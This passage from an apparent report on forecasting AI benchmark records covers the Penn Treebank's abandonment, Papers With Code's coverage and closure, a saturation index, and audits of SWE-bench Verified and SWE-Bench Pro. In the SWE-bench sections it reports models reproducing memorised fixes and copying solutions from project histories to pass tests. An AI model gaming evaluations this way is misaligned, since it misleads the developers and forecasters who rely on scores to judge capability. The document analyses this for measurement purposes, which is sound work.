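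No frontier model after GPT-3 has a score in either table, but one may have been published, because both tables omit some results. For example, neither includes *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling* (2021), which claimed the lead with a score of 44.61, using dynamic evaluation and no outside text. Scores on differently prepared copies of the text, such as the one on Hugging Face, would not be comparable with those in the tables.

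### Why researchers moved on

The Penn Treebank table on OpenCodePapers has 43 entries, of which 15 are from 2019, two from 2020, one from 2021 and one from 2023. The table is incomplete, but the drop is steep, and there was no sign that models had reached a limit. Perplexity has a minimum, since no model can predict every word of a newspaper, but nobody had shown what it is. From the smallest GPT-2 to the next size up, each doubling of the parameter count reduced the loss by about 0.3 bits per word. Between the two largest versions the reduction was 0.17 bits per doubling, and from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which also had different training data, it was 0.12. The gain per doubling was shrinking, but the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 still produced the largest improvement in the benchmark's history.

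Some researchers had complained about the dataset long before. *genCNN* (2015) tested a new network on the Penn Treebank but compared the network's variants on a larger dataset, because the Penn Treebank was too small to separate some of them. Its test set has about 82,000 words. If the surprisal of individual words has a standard deviation of 3 bits (an assumed figure) and words are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.01 bits, or a third of a point at a perplexity of 45. The claimed lead of 44.61 over 44.8 is smaller, so it could be due to chance unless a word-by-word comparison of the two models shows otherwise.

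More importantly, researchers' questions changed. In the LSTM years the Penn Treebank supplied both the training text and the test, and a better score meant a better design or training method. OpenAI used it as one of several checks on GPT-2, which had been trained on other text. The GPT-3 paper was mainly about few-shot learning, in which a model is given a few solved examples before a new one. The Penn Treebank is continuous text without separate examples, so OpenAI could only run it zero-shot, with no solved examples, and the result couldn't help answer the paper's main question. Meanwhile, Melis writes, work in the specialists' own field, purely recurrent models such as LSTMs, had "ebbed away" as attention turned to Transformers.

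Training on the web also made leakage harder to rule out. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues measured the share of eight-word sequences in each test set that also appeared in the training data. For the Penn Treebank it was 0.88%, less than the 2.67% that the test set shares with the benchmark's own training section. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain much of GPT-2's lead. By GPT-3, leakage was serious enough that OpenAI dropped five of the language-modelling sets it had used for GPT-2. Four came from Wikipedia and were entirely in GPT-3's training data, as was much of the fifth, the One Billion Word Benchmark. OpenAI kept the Penn Treebank because it predates the modern internet.

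We cannot conclude from the age of the newspaper articles that 20.5 is a clean score, because people can put old articles online. The prepared benchmark was itself online by 2014, when Zaremba and colleagues downloaded it from Mikolov's public web page. That copy was a compressed archive, which a program collecting the text of web pages would probably skip, so the score may well be clean.

Later chat models present two further obstacles. Developers train them to give answers people like, not to predict the next word in a newspaper, and this can concentrate a model's probability on a few preferred continuations. If a model gave the printed word a probability of 1/8 before chat training and 1/64 afterwards, its loss on that word rises by 3 bits, although its command of English may be unchanged. A fair test would use the model as it was before chat training, but the developer may never release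 that version.

An outsider also needs the probability that the model gave to each word of the test text, including words the model would not have generated. Outsiders could get these probabilities for GPT-3. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte text collection, reports perplexities for the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its online interface. When a service returns only generated text, only the developer can calculate a score. Neither obstacle would stop a developer from testing its own model, so the obstacles explain the lack of independent scores better than they explain the developers' silence. *The Pile* also shows that some researchers who abandoned the Penn Treebank still used perplexity, but measured it on larger and more varied text.

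### GPT-2's opposite result on the One Billion Word Benchmark

GPT-2 beat the specialist models on the Penn Treebank by 0.38 bits per word. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, it did worse than the specialist models by 0.95 bits per word, with a perplexity of 42.16 against 21.8 (lower is better). In both tests, a model predicts English news text. If comparing a model with the record measured its general skill at that task, GPT-2 should not have been far ahead on one test and far behind on the other.

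Radford and colleagues suggest two causes. The One Billion Word Benchmark gives specialists far more training text than the Penn Treebank does, all from the same source as the test. Its shuffled sentences also remove an advantage GPT-2 has in ordinary text, where it can use about a thousand preceding fragments to predict the next one. The unknown-word marker can't be the main problem here, because only 0.28% of the test words fall outside the benchmark's vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words, according to Chelba and colleagues.

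The Wikipedia benchmarks support the first explanation. On WikiText-2, which has about 2 million words of training text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.34 and the best specialist 39.14. On WikiText-103, which has roughly fifty times as much training text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.48 and the best specialist 18.3. GPT-2's perplexity hardly changed, but the best specialist's halved, so GPT-2's lead almost disappeared. Radford and colleagues did not test the effect of shuffling separately. Someone could do so by shuffling the sentences of the Penn Treebank and running GPT-2 on it again.

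Repetition may also have helped the specialists on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Chelba and colleagues had removed duplicate sentences from it, but Radford and colleagues found that 13.2% of the eight-word sequences in its test set also occur in its training set. That is about five times the share for the Penn Treebank.

GPT-2 therefore broke one record by a wide margin and left the other unchanged, mostly because the two benchmarks provided competing models with different amounts of training text. Within a single family of models, the trends on the two tests are much more alike. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, perplexity fell from 65.85 to 35.76 on the Penn Treebank and from 75.20 to 42.16 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, gains of 0.88 and 0.83 bits per word. Someone who ran every new model on either test would have measured nearly the same improvement, but the One Billion Word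 record showed none of it.

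## How benchmarks gain and lose users

The number of new Penn Treebank results on OpenCodePapers fell steeply in 2020. Such a drop lowers the reporting chance, so forecasters need to know how common these drops are and what causes them. To study this, Ott and colleagues sorted the July 2022 contents of Papers With Code by hand into tasks, such as question answering or image classification. This gave 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks in language processing and computer vision.

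### Most benchmarks have few users

A benchmark's popularity is the number of groups that publish results on it in a given period. For most benchmarks, it is very low. Only 661 of the 1,318 language benchmarks (50%) and 52% of the computer vision benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Results from one or two dates are weak evidence of a trend, so about half of these benchmarks were of little use for tracking progress, at least with the results the site held.

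Ott and colleagues also counted the papers that used each dataset, since several benchmarks can share one. The top 10% of language datasets had as many papers as the other 90% combined, so a dataset in the top group had, on average, nine times as many papers as one outside it. In computer vision, the top 5% had as many papers as the rest. Age explains part of this gap, since researchers have had more time to use older datasets. But among language datasets whose first results date from 2018, the top 22% still had as many papers as the rest, an average ratio of about 3.5 to 1.

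The real gap in use between famous and obscure benchmarks may be smaller than the recorded one. Papers With Code lacked many results, and if contributors mostly entered scores on famous benchmarks, obscure ones would look less used than they were. Ott and colleagues accept that missing data may exaggerate the pattern but still conclude that many benchmarks fail to gain users.

### Counting abandoned benchmarks

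Ott and colleagues put each benchmark into one of four classes for every year. A benchmark is new in the year of its first result. It is "reporting SOTA" (state of the art) in any later year when someone sets a new record. If nobody sets a record, it goes into a third class, whether or not anyone published a result. It is "disbanded" from the year after which no more results appear.

The third class therefore includes both benchmarks on which many groups failed to beat the record, which is evidence about capability, and benchmarks that nobody ran.

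The disbanded class has a different problem. In the last year of the data, nobody can tell whether a benchmark with no new result will get one later. Suppose 100 benchmarks are all in steady use, but each has a 60% chance of getting a new result in any year. In the last year of the data, 40 of them have no result and count as disbanded. In the year before, a benchmark counts as disbanded only if it had no result in that year or the next, which is true of 16. One year earlier, the figure is about 6. The number of disbanded benchmarks seems to rise from 6 to 16 to 40, although nobody has abandoned any of them. With one more year of data, the 40 would fall to 16.

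In the data Ott and colleagues analyzed, very few benchmarks were disbanded before 2020. More were disbanded from 2020 onwards, with the most in 2021. They warn that the data's cut-off date probably accounts for part of that peak. Their paper gives the cut-off as mid-2022 in one place and mid-2021 in another. If the earlier date is right, the data for 2021 are also incomplete.

Someone whose data ended in December 2022 would have made the same error with the Penn Treebank. OpenCodePapers has no result for it from 2022, so they would have called it disbanded, but there is one from 2023. Still, a benchmark with one result in two years is hardly in use, so counting results per year is better for forecasting than asking whether a benchmark is disbanded.

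Ott and colleagues found that no established language task stopped producing new records altogether, even though from 2019 many individual benchmarks had no new records or no results at all. This suggests that researchers who leave a benchmark often keep working on the same task but use another test.

### Why researchers choose a benchmark

Dehghani and colleagues describe how a benchmark gains users. It may start as an example in a paper about a new method, or its creators may present it as a shared challenge, often with a leaderboard. Early attention then attracts more attention. One influential paper can be enough to draw users. For example, a test of whether models make verbs agree with their subjects became more popular after researchers used it to show an advantage of recurrent networks over Transformers. When a benchmark is no longer useful, its creators or other researchers often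 publish a harder or corrected version, as happened with SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Scores then continue to improve on the new version, while the best score on the old one tends to stay the same.

Dehghani and colleagues argue that peer review keeps established benchmarks in use. Reviewers often complain that a paper did not test its method on some well-known dataset, so researchers learn that established benchmarks are the safe choice. The main example is GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models (models that first learn from a large body of general text), and every one had used GLUE. A benchmark can stay popular despite serious faults. SNLI, for example, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Authors still regarded it as close to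 compulsory after researchers found that models could often get the right answer by reading only one of the two sentences.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. *The Benchmark Lottery* has no data on what reviewers asked for, and the GLUE check covers only highly cited papers. Authors may have chosen GLUE just to compare their models with earlier ones.

A mature benchmark can also lose users. Dehghani and colleagues point out that it accumulates specialised tricks, and that a method which can't use them starts at a disadvantage. Researchers with an unusual design therefore have a reason to test it elsewhere.

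Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones to look for features that distinguish the two groups. Half of the datasets came from each field, and all had their first results in 2018.

| | Popular datasets | Unpopular datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with results (median) | 14 | 2 |
| Types of task (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
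| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Launched as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |
| Institutions among the authors (median) | 2 | 1 |

The differences in competitions and in the number of institutions were small enough to be due to chance. The other differences passed the usual 5% test, but Ott and colleagues examined seven features, and with seven independent tests there is a 30% probability that at least one will pass by luck. A common correction is to divide the 5% by seven, giving a threshold of about 0.7%. The leaderboard result (0.2%) is well below this threshold and the result for the number of task types (0.7%) is about equal to it, but the results for sub-benchmarks (1.5%) and prestigious authors (2.4%) are above it and so fail the corrected test.

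The comparison also can't show what causes popularity. The count of task types includes uses that other researchers invented later, so a dataset may have several task types because it was already popular. Ott and colleagues suggest that having a leaderboard may partly be a sign that the creators had made the whole benchmark easy to use. The leaderboard result still fits Dehghani and colleagues' claim that leaderboards help a benchmark catch on early. A forecaster could reasonably prefer a benchmark with its own leaderboard, although 13 of the 20 popular datasets didn't have one.

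### What developers report at a release

Peer review matters less for today's leading models because their developers usually present them in their own release reports, where no reviewer can insist on a particular test. For *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the benchmarks in the official reports of 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found 416 benchmarks and kept 158, after removing those with results from fewer than three models and some others.

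The paper's main table gives figures for ten of the 158 benchmarks. The most widely reported was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, with scores for 61 models. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, had scores for 56. Among tests from 2021, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) had scores for 10 models and HumanEval (short programming exercises) had scores for 4. The two leading tests both date from 2025, so a new benchmark can gain scores for about half of all new models in little more than a year, though nearly half of the models had no score even on AIME 2025.

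These totals combine 16 months, so they don't show how quickly developers dropped the older tests. Zhu and colleagues also found that benchmarks reputed to be saturated appeared less often in more recent reports. But they chose which benchmarks to compare, so this finding doesn't give a general rate of decline.

Adoption was only weakly related to quality. Benchmarks that separated models well, or that left plenty of room for improvement, were not much more widely used than others. A benchmark's quality is therefore little help in forecasting whether developers will keep reporting it. The relationship between quality and adoption might be stronger among all 416 candidates, since Zhu and colleagues had already removed the least used.

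BBQ, a test of social bias, is a popular benchmark with doubtful validity. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, so BBQ may mostly measure reasoning. Yet it was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

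Desai and colleagues also list which of their 56 benchmarks appeared in recent commercial releases. Eight releases between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, reported scores on the knowledge test MMLU or a variant of it. But Agarwal and Jain found no MMLU scores from the four frontier developers in their survey, which included the later GPT-5.6. Developers may have dropped the test in between, or the two teams may have treated its variants differently. For example, OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.4 is MMLU-Pro, a harder test whose scores can't be compared with MMLU scores.

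A benchmark's name can therefore stay popular while developers stop using the original test. AIME has the same problem, because the competition sets new questions every year. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took benchmarks from the main results tables of five recent release reports and kept those that at least two developers had used. It counted all the yearly editions of AIME as one benchmark, which makes sense for a survey of what developers care about. But a forecast question about the record on AIME 2025 concerns only that edition, and developers can abandon it for the next one.

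Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how quickly developers change which benchmarks they use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, describes benchmarks replacing one another in turn, as when MMLU-Pro followed MMLU after the leading scores had bunched together. But it leaves open whether benchmarks now have shorter useful lives. Answering that would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated histories of scores, and estimates of the scores' error.

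The shift to release reports also weakens the connection between a benchmark's popularity and the chance that developers report a new model's score on it. In the LSTM years, many groups competed on the Penn Treebank, so if one lost interest, another could still set the record. When the best models come from a few companies, the record depends on whether those companies report a score. A benchmark could have results from 61 models and still have a badly outdated record if the strongest model is not among them. Forecasters should look at whether the leading developers reported scores for their last few models, as well as the total number of users.

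### How much Papers With Code recorded

Benchmark databases can miss published results. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code held about a third of record-setting results. They picked 20 datasets at random, ten from each field, and used Google Scholar to find the 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They then read a random sample of 365 of the citing papers and found that 14, or 3.84%, contained a result that was the best at the time. If the same share applied to all 7,595 papers, about 291 would contain a record-setting result. Papers With Code had such results from 95 papers, about a third of 291.

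This estimate is rough because it relies on only 14 papers. A 95% confidence interval for their share runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, so the total number of record-setting papers could be from 175 to 481, and the site's coverage from 20% to 54%. It is also a little unclear what Ott and colleagues counted, because they mention looking for record results that the site did not already have. If all 14 were of that kind, the 291 would be only the missing papers, the total would be 386, and the coverage would be about a quarter.

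So if a question resolved according to Papers With Code, a newly published record had perhaps a one-in-three chance of counting. The invented example of the reporting chance assumed that the record-keeper enters an eligible result with probability 0.5. Using one third instead lowers the reporting chance from 0.1 to about 0.07.

A site's listed record is more likely to change when several papers beat it. If three papers each set a new record in turn, and the site independently captured each with probability one third, its listed record would change about 70% of the time but would show the best of the three results only a third of the time. In practice, missed results probably cluster, because a table that nobody maintains will miss all three.

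Ott and colleagues considered coverage of one third good enough for describing general patterns across thousands of benchmarks. A forecast question is much more sensitive to gaps, because one missing entry can change the answer. Coverage was probably better for famous results, though. Ott and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found that the papers missing from the site mostly had few citations. Anyone could also add results, so a forecaster who stood to gain from a new record could have entered it before the deadline.

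### The closure and revival of Papers With Code

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers With Code in 2018, and Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019. The site closed on 24 July 2025, according to an explainer by the online education company Coursera. In *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a user called jeffreysmith wrote that Meta had abandoned the site's original mission and "let the original community resource rot". He says he handled the acquisition and managed the team afterwards.

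If he is right, the site may have become less complete before it closed, and a lack of entries in its later years would be weak evidence that researchers had lost interest in a benchmark. But neglect of the site is a poor explanation for the Penn Treebank's drop in 2020. Ott and colleagues found that the number of language benchmarks with new results on the site peaked that year, at 432, so the drop was not part of a general collapse in the data and may have been specific to the Penn Treebank.

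After the Papers With Code site closed, its full dataset remained public on GitHub, and the paperswithcode Archive on Hugging Face includes a copy of the results tables. The archived files date from the end of July 2025, so if a question used them as its source, the reporting chance for any later model would be zero.

Ott and colleagues had advised benchmark creators to set up their leaderboards directly on Papers With Code. Anyone who relied on that advice had no working leaderboard after the site closed, and about ten months passed before a successor appeared. Niels Rogge launched the new site in May 2026 and announced it a week later, on 24 May, in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*. Rogge works at Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since agreed to buy (Fortune, 2026).

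The new site had about 3,000 results at that point, fewer than the *benchmarks* that Ott and colleagues had extracted from the old one. Rogge said in the Hacker News discussion that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that he was checking the results himself. So far he had included only high-impact papers that he already knew to be state of the art. This should work well for famous models on current benchmarks, but it is likely to miss a record that a little-known group set on an old benchmark.

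Rogge also started with the models in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models that anyone can download. The first additions therefore did not include closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. GPT-3, a closed model, holds the record on the Penn Treebank.

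## Saturated, stagnant or abandoned: reading a flat curve

A benchmark's best score can stop improving because the best models already solve nearly every solvable problem, because newer models are no better at the task than older ones, or because nobody tests newer models on the benchmark. Each cause produces the same flat line on a chart of the best score over time.

### Telling the three apart

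*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are too close to tell apart but not near the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. The ceiling is often below 100% because some items have wrong answers or faulty tests. The definition does not include human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ clearly from one another.

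A benchmark is abandoned when researchers stop running new models on it or stop publishing the results. Abandonment describes what researchers do, while saturation and stagnation describe the scores of tested models, so a benchmark can be both saturated and abandoned. This happens often, because saturation gives researchers a reason to stop using it.

| | Do recent frontier models have scores? | Gap between the top models | Distance from the ceiling | If someone ran today's best model |
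|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | Yes | Within the margin of error | Small | About the same score |
| Stagnant | Yes | Within the margin of error | Large | About the same score |
| Abandoned | No | Any | Any | Unknown, perhaps far better |

The first thing to check is the dates of the results. If developers keep testing new models and none beats the record, the benchmark is still in use. A table with no recent entries suggests abandonment, but its maintainers may have stopped adding results, so the developers' own reports are worth checking too. Distinguishing saturation from stagnation requires examining the items that the best models fail. If experts can solve those items and their answers are marked correct, there is room for improvement and the benchmark is stagnant.

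Of the three explanations for a flat curve, only stagnation gives a forecaster some reason to think progress has slowed, and even then the test may just be too noisy to show a small improvement. Saturation shows that models have mastered the items, if the test is valid, but not what they have learned since. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, said on an Epoch AI podcast that a saturated benchmark is not a problem, and that even one saturated on the day of its release is useful because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. That is a good defence of using benchmarks to describe what models can do now, but it doesn't help someone forecasting next year's score, because the score has almost no room left to rise.

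### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top models cluster with an index between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, written as fractions, and subtract to get the gap.
2. Replace the number of test items, n, with its square root. A test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance: the square root of [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n.
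4. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R. The index is exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. The study calls values from 0.7 to 0.9 "high" saturation and values of 0.9 or more "very high".

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 0.94 and the fifth-best scores 0.92, a gap of 0.02. The terms s(1 − s) are 0.0564 and 0.0736, which sum to 0.13. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.036, so R is about 0.55 and the index is about 0.74, or "high".

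Suppose the scores are 0.30 and 0.28. The gap is still 0.02, but scores near the middle of the range are noisier, so the standard error rises to about 0.064. R falls to about 0.31 and the index rises to about 0.91, or "very high", although the best model fails 70% of the items. The index alone cannot separate saturation from stagnation, because it measures only whether the top models are close together. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the "ceiling", whatever its score. They acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, and give the example of LiveBench, a regularly updated test. Its index is 0.99 at scores of about 79%, which they interpret as stagnation.

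The index also depends entirely on reported scores. Suppose the top five scores in the first example are 0.94, 0.935, 0.93, 0.925 and 0.92, and a laboratory has a private model that would score 0.99. The index stays at 0.74 until the laboratory publishes that result. Then the best score becomes 0.99, the fifth-best becomes 0.925, and the index drops below 0.01, which is "very low". On an abandoned benchmark, the index would keep its last value.

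Using the square root of n instead of n also makes a large difference. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors. But with all 10,000 items counted, the gap between 0.94 and 0.92 is about 5.5 standard errors, so an ordinary significance test would easily distinguish the two models, and the index would be practically zero. The benchmarks' ranking is more trustworthy than labels such as "high". When the team recalculated the index with full test sizes, the ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same label.

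The labels don't match the paper's own test of similarity either. Under that test, two scores are indistinguishable if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index above about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam has an index of 0.22 and a gap of 1.23 standard errors, so its top models are indistinguishable. Yet the paper labels its saturation "low" and describes its power to separate models as strong.

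### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29, of which 14 were very high. Because of the ceiling problem, some of the 29, including LiveBench, may be stagnant rather than saturated.

Saturation was at least high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a regression that included several properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks tending to be more saturated. But the study compares different benchmarks at one time and doesn't follow any of them as they age. Older benchmarks also more often had documented faults, such as mislabelled answers, which could affect how scores cluster.

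The result for test size is partly built into the formula. With scores of 0.94 and 0.92, the index is 0.93 for a benchmark of 500 items and 0.74 for one of 10,000. The relationship is real in the sense that a larger test separates models better, but it would appear even if test size had no effect on the scores.

Popularity had no clear effect on saturation. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated in the raw data, but once the team controlled for age, the correlation was 0.22 and not significant (p = 0.12). The number of developer reports that used a benchmark had almost no relationship with saturation. However, the team had mostly selected benchmarks that were already popular. Those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and the team excluded benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards. A sample like this can't show much about the effect of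 popularity, and it will contain few abandoned benchmarks.

Keeping the test items private didn't seem to help prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The number of private benchmarks is also uncertain, since a copy of Akhtar and colleagues' paper on a co-author's website lists eight. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone, but they have too little data to show that secrecy has no effect.

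### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. To build it, OpenAI paid experienced engineers to review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and remove the unfair ones.

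In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% of the problems (about 82) had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function.

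If no model could pass those 82 problems, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a record of 80.9% would be close to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. That would imply a ceiling of about 41%, roughly half of what models were already scoring.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code. The questioning did not measure how many points this exposure added to any model's score. OpenAI said it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too.

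The decision therefore rested on faulty tests and leaked solutions as well as on high scores. The Decoder also suggested a strategic motive, since contamination can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. But OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 was among the contaminated models, and OpenAI published examples that anyone can check.

Others kept using the benchmark. Anthropic reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, according to Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a third-party list of results. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, kept running new models with the same simple set-up. On its leaderboard, also titled *SWE-bench Verified*, the leading models from around February 2026 score between 76% and 79%. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, and five more models had at least 95.4%.

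With hindsight, the February slowdown was a pause well below the highest score models could reach. The saturation index would not have shown this. It is about 0.96 for the five best February-era models on Vals AI's leaderboard and about 0.92 for the top five in September. Both values count as "very high", although the best score rose by 18 points in between.

The later scores also exceed the estimated ceiling. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. OpenAI had called those 82 "extremely difficult or impossible", so either many were fairer than its reviewers thought, or models passed them by knowing or guessing details that the description left out. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 use such a detail. While solving one nearly impossible problem, the model recalled from the project's release notes the exact parameter that the hidden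 tests required. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", cites Epoch's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors. That would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%, still below the best score.

We can't tell from these scores how much of the 18-point rise reflects better programming. On problems that would take an engineer one to four hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 43% and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%. Better programming or more memorised fixes could explain that improvement. Comparing the same two models on unpublished problems of similar difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

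Vals AI then archived the benchmark as saturated and stopped running new models on it, so its record will stay at 97.0% even if models improve. In little more than six months, SWE-bench Verified went from a slowdown to a second rise, then to saturation and, on this leaderboard, abandonment. Anyone who followed only OpenAI's reports would have seen the benchmark abandoned in February and missed the second rise and the saturation.

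### The same problem in the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has 731 public problems in four programming languages. Scale Labs, which made the benchmark, reports in *SWE-Bench Pro* that the top models score about 23%, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also moved its public dashboard to the new test, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

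Doubts appeared within a day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. The most common flaw it reports is that the tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. In one case, the tests preserved a bug from the original project, so a correct solution would fail.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, while engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

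Tests that are too strict lower the highest achievable score by rejecting correct work, while tests that are too lenient raise scores by accepting incomplete work. According to the engineers, 34.1% of the problems were broken, including 9.4% whose main fault was leniency. If models could pass all the lenient problems but no other broken ones, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best score was already 80.3%, so models must have passed some problems that should have been nearly impossible. Copying may explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' stored histories.

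An audit is still the best way to estimate a benchmark's ceiling, but models scored above the estimate on both benchmarks. A forecaster who reads that a benchmark "can't go above 84%" should therefore allow for higher scores.

### Diagnosing the Penn Treebank

The saturation index does not apply directly to the Penn Treebank, because the benchmark is scored by perplexity, which is not a share of correct answers. The standard error formula needs a score s between 0 and 1. For a perplexity of 20.5, s(1 − s) is about −400, which has no real square root. Akhtar and colleagues say that other kinds of score need their own estimates of uncertainty.

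One can adapt the index by using bits per word and measuring how much the surprise varies from word to word. If, as before, the standard deviation is 3 bits and there are about 82,000 independent test words, the study's square-root rule counts these as about 286 words, and the standard error of the gap between two models is about 0.25 bits. GPT-3's lead over GPT-2 is 0.80 bits, or 3.2 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.00004. This compares first place with GPT-2 instead of fifth place, but the gap to fifth place would be larger.

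The top models on the record that allows outside text are therefore easy to tell apart, which rules out saturation and stagnation among the tested models. Neither public table has a score for any frontier model after GPT-3. This pattern fits abandonment, which began while scores were still improving quickly.

For networks trained only on the benchmark's own text, by contrast, the best score with dynamic evaluation improved by only 0.06 bits per word from 2019 to 2022. The adapted index for those two scores is about 0.94, so this record looks much more like stagnation. The evidence is weak because few groups were still competing by then, and the small gain may mainly reflect how little effort went into the benchmark. After 2022 this record, too, looks abandoned.

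Abandonment explains why the record perplexity has stayed at 20.5, but it doesn't prove that newer models would do better. Progress could also have stagnated, with today's models still scoring about 20.5, though the steady gains from larger models up to GPT-3 make that unlikely. Someone could check by running a recent model on the standard copy of the text, provided the model has had no chat training and has not seen the test text. A perplexity of 12, for example, would show that the flat record had hidden a large improvement. A perplexity near 20 could mean either stagnation or saturation, because nobody knows the lowest score possible on this text.

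## What forecast questions on language benchmarks ended up measuring

A forecast of a benchmark record can be wrong because models improved faster or slower than expected, because nobody published a result, or because the rules excluded results that forecasters thought would count. Past Metaculus questions include all of these cases, and the published outcome alone rarely shows which one occurred.

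### The Penn Treebank question for 2019

Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* (2019) opened on 19 January, at the start of the benchmark's busiest year. Its 33 forecasters gave a median of 39.6, with half of their probability between 35.5 and 44.3, and the question resolved at 50.1. The community's baseline score was −85.3, much worse than the score of about zero for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range.

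By the end of 2019, several groups had published perplexities lower than 50.1, the figure that makes forecasters seem to have expected far more progress than occurred. GPT-2 reached 35.76 in February, and in September Melis and colleagues reported 44.8 for the Mogrifier LSTM with dynamic evaluation. The 50.1 score is from the same network *without* dynamic evaluation.

To arrive at 50.1, the administrator must have left out models trained on outside text and scores that used dynamic evaluation. The administrator must also have passed over an average of five networks at 47.17, either because it combined several networks or because it dated from 2018. The 50.1 could be a mistake, but someone who carelessly copied the top score from NLP-progress would have got 44.8, which is listed well above 50.1. The administrator more likely excluded the other scores deliberately, although we can't tell from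 the number how explicit the written rules were. Specialists also kept the two kinds of score apart. *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling*, for example, gives them separate columns.

The choice of rule changes even the direction of the forecasters' error:

| What counts | Best at the end of 2019 | The median forecast of 39.6 was |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text allowed, no dynamic evaluation | 35.76 | too pessimistic by 0.15 bits per word |
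| Benchmark text only, dynamic evaluation allowed | 44.8 | too optimistic by 0.18 bits |
| Benchmark text only, no dynamic evaluation | 50.1 | too optimistic by 0.34 bits |

An administrator who used the table that OpenCodePapers preserves might have given yet another answer, 31.3, which is BERT-Large-CAS's perplexity per word fragment.

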